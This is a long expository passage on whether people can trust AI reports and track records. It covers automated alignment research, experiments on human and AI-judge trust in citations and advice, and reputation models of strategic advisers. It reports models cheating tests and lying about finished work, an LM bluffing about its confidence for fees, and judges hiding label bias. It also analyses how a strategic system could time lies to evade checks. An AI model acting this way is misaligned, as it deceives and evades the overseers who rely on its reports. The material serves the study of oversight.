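Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make, which reviewers aren't used to looking for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes a test for scheming and saves it in a file called "scheming_test.py". If the model under test can see the file name, it may realize that this is a test. A reviewer could fix this in seconds but might not think to check the file name. Later, agents may rely on arguments that people cannot follow, and may produce more research than anyone has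 time to read properly.

Even research without mistakes can lead to a wrong conclusion if people treat related results as independent. Suppose agents produce ten papers, each of which finds no sign of scheming. Each paper was certain to get this result if the model is not scheming, and had a 50% chance of getting it if the model is. If the papers are independent, their combined likelihood ratio is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which lowers the probability of scheming from 50% to 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case every paper would find no sign of scheming whether or not the model is scheming. The combined ratio is then only about 10, and the probability of scheming is 9%. Another hundred papers based on the same theory would barely change it. Agents that share their training are especially likely to share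 such assumptions, and human reviewers have common biases too.

As evidence that this is already happening, Bowkis and colleagues cite figures from the developers. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of samples. Both are older models, and somebody caught these errors, so the figures show that models cut corners when a task is too hard but not how many errors escape review. The comparison with human researchers, who also write for approval and share biases, is mostly an argument from how training works. Bowkis and colleagues propose to test it by having one team tell an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team looks for them with AI help. That would be useful, though errors an agent plants on request may be easier or harder to find than those that result from training.

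### Reasons for optimism

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, takes the same problem seriously but is more hopeful. He distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. A reader checking a string theory textbook's accuracy can study the physics, or can look into the authors' reputations and the peer review. People usually do some of both. For example, a detective may believe Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, but those qualities are evidence only if Bob couldn't have invented such a good story. When people can no longer judge the outputs, they have to predict how a system that does well on tasks they can judge will behave on tasks they can't.

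Carlsmith thinks experiments can help answer this. If people can grade physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not 3, they can train a model on level 1 and see how well it does on level 2. That gives them some evidence about how it would do on level 3. Researchers could also pretend not to know things, for example by keeping recent results in string theory out of a model's training data and then seeing whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce them. Or they could insert subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and measure whether AI assistance helps people find them.

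Carlsmith also divides research by how people evaluate it. Some research aims to improve a number. "Normal science", like biology, is harder to evaluate, but experiments and mathematics eventually settle many of its disputes. In "conceptual research", such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people can only think and argue, and their record of reaching agreement is poor. Carlsmith expects much alignment research to resemble normal science. Companies could automate that part first and use it to run huge numbers of experiments on how to evaluate the rest. Businesses also have good commercial reasons to solve this evaluation problem, because they want AI systems that do hard-to-grade work well.

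His argument is weakest on the final safety assessment, which he agrees is partly conceptual because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence. A company can run excellent experiments and still misjudge what the results show together. He also says the step from easier to harder problems does not work for a scheming model, since it could do well on the graded problems for its own reasons.

*Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (Clymer, 2025) responds to the "garbage in, garbage out" objection that if researchers don't know how to make powerful AI safe, an AI trained on their judgments will only repeat their confusions. Clymer proposes grading how agents change their minds, including whether they respond sensibly to evidence and notice what they don't know, instead of grading their conclusions. Graders would use questions on which they have no strong opinions,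 such as how student loan policy affects university enrollment. He compares the graders to sweepers in curling, who guide a moving stone but do not place it on the target.

Clymer suggests testing this by training agents without any data from after 2020 and checking whether they can forecast later events and discover the main results in various fields. This is a much better test than asking whether their reasoning looks good, because the answers already exist and don't depend on the graders' taste. He thinks agents only need to reach better conclusions than people would. He admits that agents might by default learn to flatter their graders. His argument requires agents that mostly try to do their job and continue to do so as the work gets harder.

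His critics in the comments doubt that the second part will hold. One points out that the worrying kind of bad research looks much like good research, and that finding a language model's mistakes in mathematics can take longer than doing the work from scratch. Clymer answers that agents trained to look for subtle problems would find them too, to the extent that people do. That is reasonable for problems people eventually notice, but it doesn't cover those that most concern Bowkis and colleagues. Another critic argues that an agent must not be able to tell original research from work that people know how to grade, and that hiding the difference might require withholding so much knowledge that the agent would be a poor researcher.

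### What would make a record carry over?

For a record on checkable claims to support an uncheckable one, the two kinds of claim should go wrong for the same reasons. When the plant's system misreads a log, it has usually confused two codes. When it misjudges whether an alarm would give enough warning in a fire, it may have misunderstood how smoke moves through the building. Its skill at reading logs is therefore little reason to trust its judgment about alarms. Bowkis and colleagues similarly warn that an agent may learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests very accurately, but if those tests don't measure honesty, this will not help it design one that does.

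Accuracy would also have to fall predictably as the claims get harder. Suppose a system is wrong about 2% of level 1 problems and 4% of level 2 problems. Its error rate at level 3 might be 6% if each level adds the same amount, or 8% if errors double. It might be 50% if level 3 requires something that the easier levels didn't test. Results from two levels are not enough to tell which. Results from five or six levels would give a better idea of the trend, but the error rate at the next level would still be a guess.

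The record has to measure whether the system's claims were true, not whether people approved of them. If the people whose approval trained the system also decide which of its past claims were right, they will overlook the same errors both times. The manager could ask an engineer from another company to check the sample or, better, use a physical test. Finally, for the record to apply to new claims, the system would have to behave the same way when it can tell that nobody will check. Ordinary sampling cannot establish this, and a system with its own aims may have reasons to behave differently.

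A claim that is too expensive to check every time may still be worth checking on a sample. The manager can't start a fire in the plant to test its smoke alarms, but she could hire a laboratory to test a random sample of 60 in a smoke-filled room. If the system predicts beforehand how each alarm will perform and is right every time, its error rate on such predictions is probably below 5%. It could still be wrong about how smoke would reach those alarms in the real building, but she would have a record on something much closer to the question than a log. Forecasts that an alarm will fail next winter are even easier to check, since she only has to write them down and wait.

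Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* suggests that people could defer fully to AI on some tasks while keeping control over others. At the plant, the manager might let the system sort the logs without supervision, because she can measure how often it gets them wrong. She could keep an engineer in charge of its forecasts at least until the end of the winter, when she can count how many came true.

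## How people and AI judges weigh sources and records in practice

Many people trust an AI system from the start, and whether they later change their minds depends largely on whether anyone tells them about its mistakes. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found this in four experiments whose hypotheses they had published in advance.

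Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. One asked which is smoother, a billiard ball or the Earth shrunk to the same size. Participants got about half right, as they would have by guessing. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. In the first three experiments the adviser was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since withdrawn. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to make things up.

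In the first four conversations, the adviser built a track record by arguing for the right answer in all four, in two, or in none. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how many participants switched to its answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, while others got no feedback.

| Fifth question | Feedback? | Adviser right in all four | Right in two | Right in none |
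|---|---|---|---|---|
| One the participant was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| One the participant was unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| One the participant was confidently right about | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| One the participant was confidently right about | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

The first row comes from 123 students and the second from another 128. The last two rows come from a third experiment, which randomly assigned 203 students to get feedback or not.

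With feedback, people did use the adviser's record, but this didn't always help them, because a good record made them easier to mislead. In the third experiment, the adviser's last answer was always wrong, and participants had started out 95% confident of the right one. The 67% had therefore seen the adviser be right four times and then gave up a correct answer for its wrong one.

People were also slow to stop following a bad adviser. In the first experiment, 61% followed one that had just been wrong four times in a row. They had little confidence in their own answers to the last question, and Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% of participants would have switched by chance. But when a question has only two options, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because people can pick the other answer. Most participants did not do that, even though they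 rated this adviser's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7.

Without feedback, the adviser's record made no detectable difference, as the gap between 38% and 48% is small enough to be chance. These participants had not seen the record, so the result doesn't mean they ignored it. They did notice some of the errors. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, an adviser that disagreed with them persuaded 81% when arguing for the truth and 48% when arguing for a falsehood. They resisted many of its false claims and then trusted it as much as anyone else did on the last question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

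### Why trust starts high

The researchers had expected people to be wary at first and to trust the adviser more as it built a good record. In the fourth experiment, which used GPT-5, the AI adviser persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it in the first conversation, before it had any record. After four correct answers it persuaded 90%, which is not a significant rise. A fairer comparison, in which the adviser was equally likely to be right both times, shows a rise from 74% to 90%, so a good record probably makes an adviser more persuasive. An adviser that had been right only half the time persuaded 55%.

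The participants had some reason to start with high trust, because they did no better than guessing and a chatbot that nobody has told to lie can usually answer questions like these. They may have judged the new adviser by other chatbots they had used, which is reasonable when there is nothing better to go on. But trust that starts near the maximum has little room to rise, and it falls only when people hear about errors.

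The fourth experiment also compared AI advisers with human ones. The researchers recruited American adults online and gave all of them feedback. Of the 263 who received advice, 140 talked to GPT-5 and 123 to another participant, and the researchers did not tell them which. Across all five conversations, people ended up with the AI adviser's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. A good record helped the AI advisers much more than the human ones. In the last conversation, AI advisers with a perfect record persuaded 90% of people and those with a mixed record persuaded 55%. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

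These human advisers were not experts. They argued for assigned answers, nearly half of which contradicted their own, and their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's. Even when defending a true answer, they said something false in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the AI. One claimed that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity". People probably give an adviser little credit for a right answer supported by a silly reason. The result is better evidence of how people weigh chatbots against uninformed strangers than of how the safety manager would weigh her system against an experienced engineer.

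All four experiments used short conversations about questions that mattered little to the participants, who earned nothing extra for accuracy. People might be more careful with an alarm. Still, in the third experiment, a fluent argument made the adviser more persuasive. On the last question, where the adviser's answer was always wrong, 42% of students who had a conversation adopted it, compared with 17% of those who saw only a one-line message giving the answer without reasons.

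### Citations that few people check

Even a citation unrelated to the question can make an answer more convincing. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports a March 2024 experiment in which 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw citations to web pages that a search engine had found for that answer, while others saw links picked at random from earlier participants' questions.

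Answers without citations scored 7.73 on average, those with one scored 8.10, and those with five scored 8.17. Most of the increase came with the first citation, and the difference between one and five was not significant.

The paper's abstract emphasizes that trust rose even when the citations were random, while the results section emphasizes that people trusted random citations less than valid ones. After adjusting for age, politics and other factors, valid citations added 0.39 points to an answer's trust score. Answers with random citations scored 0.27 lower than those with valid ones, and so only 0.13 higher than answers with no citations. Judging by the sample sizes, that 0.13 has a standard error of roughly 0.1, so it could easily be chance. The analysis also treats 3,040 ratings from 303 people as independent, which makes the estimates look more precise than they are. The experiment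 is good evidence that citations raise trust and that people partly notice bad ones, but weak evidence that random citations raise trust compared with none.

Participants checked only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, or just under 10%. Checking meant moving the mouse over a citation to see its web address. Nobody had to open the page, so the share who read a source was presumably even lower. Answers that people checked got lower ratings, though the experiment can't establish whether checking made people doubt an answer or they checked because they already doubted it. When people checked an answer with random citations, they trusted it no more than an answer with none. But their trust in the chatbot's later answers did not detectably fall, much as Jones's participants rejected false claims without turning against the adviser.

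*Search Arena* (2025) found a similar pattern in a larger set of user choices between answers from AI models that search the web. Each additional supporting citation was associated with a higher preference, with a coefficient of 0.29, but irrelevant citations had almost the same coefficient, 0.27. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect, although they should have counted heavily against the answer. For scientific questions, however, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* that human judges preferred fewer but more diverse citations.

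### When people do read the evidence

People read sources much more often when they can open them without leaving the page. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess an AI system's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. Participants had up to five minutes per claim and could accept the verdict or say that it needed more research. Two evidence documents were one click away in the same window. Sixty-four percent of participants opened both documents for every claim they assessed, and only three people opened none. In earlier studies, where people had to follow a link to another site to read the evidence, between 10% and 28% did so.

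People were less likely to open all the evidence when the AI system explained its verdict in writing. Among participants who saw only the verdict and the system's degree of certainty, 83% opened all of it, compared with about 56% of those who also got an explanation. This did not noticeably affect whether they followed the system. Across the groups, people accepted 73% of its correct verdicts and 36% of its incorrect ones, so they could evidently tell the two apart to some extent. Those who trusted the system less relied more on the evidence.

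Warren and colleagues removed the names of the sources and told participants to treat every source as reasonably reliable. Many still tried to guess the sources from the format or from whether the document contained statistics. One participant described siding with the AI when the evidence had "actual numbers and data from respectable sources", although the sources were unnamed and only the numbers had made them seem respectable. People in a plant might likewise trust a log full of precise readings from a faulty sensor.

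People don't necessarily act on better evidence. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that splits an AI answer into separate claims and matches each with evidence from scientific papers. It marks claims the papers don't support and points out what the answer omits. In an experiment, 26 NASA researchers edited two AI-written drafts about Mars exploration, one with the tool and one with ordinary links to the source text.

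PaperTrail lowered participants' trust in the language model from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale, but it did not change how much of the model's text they kept. On a measure of reliance where 1 means no edits, they scored 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without it. Participants also found PaperTrail harder to use.

The participants' comments suggest why greater doubt did not lead to more editing. They had about 20 minutes per task, the system was slow, and the extra panels cluttered a small laptop screen. One participant wrote that, because of the time limit, "I depended on the AI more". Another asked questions to verify the draft and then edited nothing. Martin-Boyle and colleagues add that people seldom find out whether their edits improved a text, so they have little chance to learn when their doubts are justified.

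The experiment measured reliance by counting changed words rather than corrected errors, so someone who checked a sound paragraph and left it alone would score as highly reliant. With only 26 participants, it could also have missed a moderate effect. It does show that a company can't tell whether a review works by asking reviewers how skeptical they feel.

### Losing the option to say "I don't know"

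An overseer who doubts a claim can withhold judgment. The safety manager can say that she doesn't know whether the alarm failed, and send an engineer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) found that people are much less likely to say they don't know when an AI answer is available. In five experiments, 3,132 participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer.

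In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, while people who could ask an AI system declined 6% of the time. When the experiment was repeated, the rates were 44% and 3%. In the next experiment, access to AI raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100, while the rate of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%.

Accuracy fell because the researchers deliberately picked questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong, so that following its advice could not be the sensible choice in hindsight. Participants did not know this, and with a better model many of their answers would have been right. The experiments show that people nearly stopped declining to answer when they were given an AI answer, whether or not it was any good.

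Financial stakes made people with AI access only slightly more willing to decline to answer. In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, so answering paid only if they were more likely to be right than wrong. With a reminder before every question, people with AI access declined 8% of the time, up from 2%, while people without AI declined 41% of the time. Those playing for money also asked for the AI's advice less often and were right more often. In the last experiment, the advice appeared unrequested, as summaries do in many search engines, and without stakes the rate of declining fell from 35% to 1%.

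A second AI opinion that disagrees with the first might bring back some doubt. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave 348 people advice from one, three or five AI advisers on tasks such as predicting a person's income. People were more accurate with three advisers than with one, but five did not improve accuracy further. When the advisers largely agreed, people relied on them too much, and a single dissenting adviser reduced this overreliance. All the advisers had learned from the same 500 cases, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked.

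### AI judges and the names of authorities

Companies increasingly use AI models to compare and grade the output of other models, because people can't read it all. Boredom doesn't affect the grading, but these judges often have only the text of an answer and no access to the sources it names.

A source's name alone can sway a model. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gave 13 models conflicting information attributed to different kinds of source. All of them preferred information with a named source to information without one, and 11 preferred both governments and newspapers to both private individuals and social media users. That ranking is often sensible, since a government statistics office is usually a better source on unemployment than an anonymous account. But anyone can type the name of a government office into an answer. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, RN and Kumar, 2026) also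 cites work by Schuster and colleagues in which repeating the information from a less credible source could reverse such preferences.

Labels on the answers themselves have a similar effect. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad and Rohban (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose between pairs of arbitrarily labeled answers. Both models most favored answers labeled as an expert's, followed by an ordinary person's, a language model's, and an unknown author's. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found the same order. In that study, GPT-4o chose the first answer 18 percentage points more often when the first was labeled "expert" and the second "unknown" than when the labels were swapped.

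The judges' written reasons almost never mentioned the labels. An overseer who read a judge's explanation to check whether the decision was fair would therefore usually find a discussion of the answers' merits and no sign that the labels had decided the outcome.

### Invented references

*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether fake sources sway AI judges. The researchers took 500 questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, and had a language model add invented citations, institutional names and scholarly jargon to the wrong answer, while the right one stayed plain. Three judges then tried to pick the right answer, first with ordinary instructions and then with a warning about authority bias. In a separate condition, they reviewed their first verdict for bias and decided again.

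| Judge | Right with ordinary instructions | Right after a warning | Right after reviewing its verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |

Gemma did about as well as chance. The paper doesn't report how the judges did before anyone added the references, so the table alone can't show how many mistakes the references caused. A companion test used the same collection of questions but gave the wrong answer a confident tone instead of references, and the right answer a hesitant one. Claude chose correctly 99.0% of the time and Gemma 92.8%. The judges evidently knew most of the answers, so the fake references and jargon probably caused many of the mistakes in the first test, although they appeared together and either could be responsible.

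The warning may be less effective than it appears, because in this test the answer with references was always wrong. A judge that distrusted every reference would have scored 100%, but it would also penalize the many real answers that cite real sources. According to Yin and colleagues, a judge asked to review its own verdict typically recognized that a citation was fabricated and the claim false, yet still declared the verdict unbiased.

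Some evidence suggests that models can be too suspicious of references. Khurana and colleagues gave seven models true and false claims with real references, invented references or none. The study tested how models respond to a claim, not how they grade answers. Adding an invented reference to a true claim raised the error rate in every model, by 3 to 22 percentage points. Ideally it would have had no effect, because an invented reference is a bad reason to believe a claim but doesn't make the claim false. Real references to true claims also raised the error rate in six of the seven models.

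When claims were false, invented references made three of the models more accurate and three less accurate. The prestige of the cited journal made little difference. An overseer can't correct for a judge's response to references by applying a standard discount, because even the direction of the error depends on the model and the claim.

AI judges can also pass on their preferences, because developers use their judgments to train new systems. Hou and colleagues found that language models had some stronger preferences about citations than people did, even though the models could not see the sources, and that these preferences varied between models. A system trained with a judge that rewards the appearance of a reference can learn to supply references whether or not they support its claims.

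### When nobody reports back

Suppose a software update makes the plant's system worse, and it now flags 10% of sound logs instead of 5%. Out of 1,000 logs, it still flags 90 of the 100 faulty ones, but it also flags 90 sound ones. The share of its flags that are correct drops from 67% to 50%. Every flag still links to a log, and the reports read as well as before. If the manager doesn't open the links, and the engineers fix what they find without telling her which alarms turned out to be working, the only change she can notice is that there are more flags. That could equally mean the plant is getting older.

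Either habit would reveal the problem. A reviewer who opened the links would find support for about 54% of flags, down from 69%, and checking about a hundred would make the drop fairly clear. If engineers recorded each false alarm, their records would show it. Adding an AI judge that reads only the system's reports would not, because it would have no more access to the logs or alarms than the manager has. The easiest improvement is probably for the engineer to send the manager one line after each visit saying whether the alarm worked, including when it did.

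## How a strategic system can exploit its record

If the engineer tells the manager after every visit whether the alarm worked, the manager will gradually build a record of how accurate the system's reports have been. An honest system may still do worse on unfamiliar tasks than its record suggests. A strategic system poses a different problem because it can choose when to be wrong.

Economists studied this problem in human advisers long before it became a concern in AI. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, models a person who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain. People can show that they are reliable only through their actions, so they benefit from building a reputation by giving accurate and valuable information. This can sustain a long relationship without a binding contract. In some situations, however, they gain by exploiting that reputation.

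Suppose an adviser's interests are opposed to the manager's. He gains 1 if she believes a lie about a routine question and 50 if she believes a lie about whether to shut the plant. Once she catches him lying, she will never trust him again. If he lies about the first routine question, he gains 1 and gives up his chance at 50. He does better to answer every routine question truthfully and then lie about the shutdown.

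A manager who understood this would discount the adviser's answer about the shutdown, however good his record was. The adviser would then gain less by waiting, and might do better to lie earlier. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, reports that Sobel, and later Bénabou and Laroque in another version of the model, found that an adviser with opposed interests sometimes tells the truth to build his reputation and sometimes lies to exploit it.

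### Why 200 correct answers may show nothing

Suppose 10% of the systems on the market are strategic. The manager gives hers 200 low-stakes questions, and it answers all of them correctly. If a strategic system would do this just as reliably as an honest one, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the probability that hers is strategic is still 10%. By the rule of three, 200 correct answers put the error rate below about 1.5%, but only for low-stakes questions.

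Suppose that a strategic system would lie on a fifth of high-stakes claims and cannot tell which of them the manager will check. She checks 20 and finds them all true. An honest system would certainly pass (ignoring honest mistakes for the moment), while a strategic one would pass with probability 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%. These 20 checks give her far more evidence than the 200 did, because they lower the odds that her system is strategic from 1/9 to about 0.0013, a probability of 0.13%.

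The result depends heavily on how often a strategic system would lie and whether it can recognize a check:

| Behavior of a strategic system on high-stakes claims | Probability that the system is strategic after 20 clean checks |
|---|---|
| Lies on 1 in 5, and cannot recognize checks | 0.13% |
| Lies on 1 in 20, and cannot recognize checks | 3.8% |
| Lies on 1 in 5, except when it recognizes a check, which it does nine times in ten | 6.9% |
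| Recognizes every check | 10% |

If a system lies on 20% of claims but tells the truth whenever it recognizes a check, and it recognizes nine checks in ten, it will lie on only 2% of the claims that the manager checks. Checking claims at random makes the checks harder to predict, although the system might still notice something unusual about a claim that someone is about to check. Past checks, however many, cannot expose a system that plans to lie only once, about a future decision.

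Honest systems make mistakes too, which makes a strategic system's lies harder to identify. Suppose both kinds get 2% of high-stakes claims wrong by accident, and the manager finds one error in her 20 checks. The probability that her system is strategic falls from 10% to 1.7%, so she would be right to treat the error as probably an accident. A strategic system that lies rarely can therefore keep her trust even after she catches a lie, as long as the lie looks like a mistake.

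### Starting with small stakes

Many overseers would give a new system minor tasks and add more important ones as it proves itself. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) explains why relationships often develop this way. In its model the roles are reversed, so the adviser's motives are known and the decision maker may be biased. A biased decision maker who acts on her bias stops receiving honest advice, which gives her a good reason to behave well while the larger decisions are still to come.

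In one of their examples, the decision maker has a 90% chance of being biased, and each of ten decisions matters four times as much as the one before. A biased decision maker behaves exactly like an unbiased one for the first six decisions, so her reputation does not change. She sometimes acts on her bias from the seventh decision on. The first six decisions carry only about 0.4% of the total stakes, while the last carries about 75%.

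Raising the stakes gradually is still sensible, because it limits the damage from an early betrayal and gives a biased party a reason to cooperate. But the good behavior it produces is weak evidence about motives. If a plant manager lets a system decide on shutdowns because it sorted logs well, the manager may be relying on the part of its record that is uninformative about its motives.

### The Confidence Game

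A strategic system's goal may simply be to get more work. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) analyzes an AI agent that states its confidence before each task. The user then either pays the agent a fee to attempt the task or does it herself, which takes more effort but always succeeds. The agent collects the fee even if it fails. If the user does the task herself, she learns nothing about how the agent would have done.

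She is uncertain about both the agent's honesty and its ability. A more able agent more often gets tasks that are easy for it. The agent knows whether the current task is easy or hard and reports high or low confidence. An honest agent always reports truthfully, while a strategic agent reports whatever will earn it the most fees over two rounds.

If r is the value of a finished task, e the cost of the user's own effort and c the fee, she should delegate when the chance of success is above

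1 − (e − c)/r.

Suppose a finished task is worth 100, her effort costs 50 and the fee is 10, so the threshold is 0.6. Suppose also that easy and hard tasks are equally common, and that the agent succeeds at 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. With an honest agent, she delegates the easy tasks and gains 30 on each compared with doing them herself.

In the last round, a strategic agent has no future fees to protect, so it reports high confidence on every task. If half of all agents are strategic, a third of high-confidence reports come from hard tasks, and the chance of success after such a report falls from 90% to 70%. The user still delegates, but her average gain per task, including tasks she does herself, falls from 15 to 7.5.

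Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium in either round, even the first, when the agent has a reputation to protect. If the user expected honesty, a strategic agent would do better by misreporting. She would take a report of high confidence to mean that the task was easy, and would blame any failure on bad luck. An agent with a hard task could therefore claim high confidence, collect the fee and fail without damaging its reputation.

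How much the agent bluffs depends on what it would lose by failing. When its reputation is strong enough to survive a failure, it bluffs on every hard task. When one failure would lose it the next fee, it weighs that loss against the fee it can have now. In the example above, a bluff on a hard task fails 70% of the time, so the agent does better by bluffing every time if it values today's fee at more than 0.7 times tomorrow's. A more patient agent still bluffs on some hard tasks, because if it never did, the user would again forgive every failure and it could bluff without penalty.

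Under these conditions, a patient agent bluffs more often when the user is more confident in its honesty and ability, because the user is then quicker to blame a failure on luck. An overseer who relaxes after a long run of good results may therefore give a strategic system more room to exaggerate.

### Why an agent might understate its confidence

An agent can also protect its record by avoiding hard tasks. If it admits low confidence on a hard task, the user does the task herself and never sees the agent fail. In the example, an agent that receives only easy tasks has a success rate of 90%, though it would succeed at only 60% of all tasks. Its reports are honest, but anyone who takes 90% as its success rate on all tasks will greatly overestimate it.

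Arghal and colleagues use "under-reporting" to mean claiming low confidence on an easy task. This would normally lose the agent a fee. The agent benefits only if the user treats a low report at least as favorably as a high one, which requires her to believe that fewer than half of agents are honest. Honest agents report every easy task as easy, so strategic agents must outnumber them to reverse the meaning of the reports. In these equilibria, the user correctly infers that strategic agents call all their easy tasks hard and some of their hard tasks easy.

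That seems an unlikely way for a company and its software to behave. Hiding failures by avoiding hard tasks is much easier to imagine. The safety manager can guard against it by testing the system on some of the tasks it declined, which the user in the Confidence Game cannot do.

### A language model in the agent's place

Arghal and colleagues then had a language model play the agent. They gave it the true probability that it would succeed at each task, so it could not be overconfident by mistake. They tested 100 combinations of how much the user trusted its honesty and ability and how much the current fee mattered.

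On average, the model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks where the researchers had told it that it would probably fail. It also claimed high confidence on 98% of the tasks where they had told it that it would probably succeed, so it almost never under-reported. The 56% includes situations in which the user would not have delegated the task regardless of the model's report, so the model did not benefit from a false one.

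Where the theory predicts that the agent will bluff on every hard task, the model bluffed on about 72% of them. It apparently wasn't holding back out of honesty, because when the researchers asked what it expected to earn from each report and the two amounts differed, it chose the report with the higher amount 95% of the time. But it underestimated the user's trust, putting the chance that she would delegate after a high report at 68% on average in cases where she was certain to. A model that understood the user better might bluff more.

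In a further test, the model answered real multiple-choice mathematics questions and estimated its chance of being right. Outside the game, its average confidence was 82% and its accuracy 73%, a gap of about 10 percentage points. Inside the game, the gap was 19 points. When the model reported at least 90% confidence, it was right 87% of the time outside the game and 74% inside it. If an overseer measured the system's calibration in a test where its reports didn't bring in work, and then used the system where they did, the test result would understate its overconfidence.

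The researchers also calculated that a user who took the model's reports in the first experiment at face value would lose 68% of what she could have gained by delegating to an honest agent. About 71% of that loss comes from information missing from the reports. If an agent gives the same report for easy and hard tasks, even a user who knows exactly how often it bluffs cannot tell which task is which. By being skeptical, she could recover only the remaining 29% of the loss.

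Users can also be too skeptical. When every agent was strategic but more than 73% were able, a user who believed the reports did better than one who knew how the agents bluffed but misjudged how many were honest or able. The skeptical user turned down too many agents worth hiring. But if fewer than 64% were able, the trusting user would have been better off without AI.

These figures come from a simplified model with two rounds and two levels of confidence, though Arghal and colleagues argue that the second round can represent everything that comes later. The agent's private estimate is perfectly calibrated, and it earns money only when the user delegates. The user updates her beliefs exactly as Bayes' rule requires but considers only the current task, so she never delegates just to learn about the agent. No people took part, so the 68% loss is calculated rather than observed. The experiment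 is good evidence that a language model will exaggerate when it benefits from doing so, but it does not establish how often deployed systems have that incentive.

### Well-meaning systems can protect their reputations too

In Sobel's model, an honest adviser always tells the truth. Morris drops this assumption. His good adviser wants exactly what the decision maker wants, but also wants people to listen to her next time. One of his examples is a Cold War analyst who favored better relations with Cuba and did not want to seem soft on communism.

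Something similar could happen at the plant if the system's supplier also sells replacement alarms. The manager may suspect that the supplier has designed the system to report faults that do not exist. Suppose the probability of a fault is 50%, and an honest system judges correctly 90% of the time. If she trusts the system completely, its report of a fault raises her estimate from 50% to 90%. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that it reports a fault whether or not one exists, the same report raises her estimate to only 63%. A strategic system might therefore leave out a minor fault today to reduce her suspicion and make her more likely to act on its later warnings.

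In Morris's model, making the recommendation that a biased adviser favors always damages the speaker's reputation, even when the recommendation turns out to be right, because biased advisers make it more often. If a good adviser cares enough about her reputation, her advice becomes useless. Watching for bias also restrains biased advisers and helps to identify them, and Morris finds that these benefits can be larger or smaller than the costs. The manager should at least not trust a system less for reporting a fault that an engineer then confirms.

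### Paying for an accurate probability

An overseer who learns the outcomes can reward accuracy directly with a proper scoring rule, which scores probability reports so that stating one's true belief gives the best expected score. One example is the quadratic score, also called the Brier score. Its penalty is the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false.

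Suppose the system believes that a claim has a 40% chance of being true. If it reports 0.4, its expected penalty is 0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.24. If it reports 0.6, the expected penalty is 0.4 × 0.4² + 0.6 × 0.6² = 0.28. The exaggeration costs it 0.04, which is the square of 0.2, the amount it added. This holds in general. When the true probability is p and the system reports r, the extra penalty is

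(r − p)².

Honest reporting is therefore best if the score is the system's only incentive. But the overseer usually uses the reported probability to make a decision. For example, she might let the system act on its own when it reports a high enough chance of success, and the system may have an incentive to get that permission. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) analyzes reports that affect both the system's score and whether it gets approval. It builds on Craig Boutilier's work on experts who have a stake in the decisions they advise on.

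Let β be the price the system pays per unit of penalty and γ the value it places on approval. If it reports r and gets approval, the system gains γ and pays an extra β(r − p)² for exaggerating. It will therefore exaggerate to reach the approval bar whenever the distance is no more than the square root of γ/β. (At exactly that distance it has nothing to gain or lose.)

Suppose the manager benefits from approving claims with at least a 60% chance of being true, and γ/β is 0.04. The system is then willing to add up to 0.2 to its report. If she sets the bar at the obvious place, 0.6, she will approve claims with a true chance as low as 0.4. Lovén and Tarkoma's solution is to raise the bar by the amount the system is willing to add:

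bar = break-even + √(γ/β) = 0.6 + √0.04 = 0.8.

| True chance | Report with the bar at 0.6 | Approved? | Report with the bar at 0.8 | Approved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | No | 0.3 | No |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | Yes | 0.5 | No |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | Yes | 0.8 | Yes |
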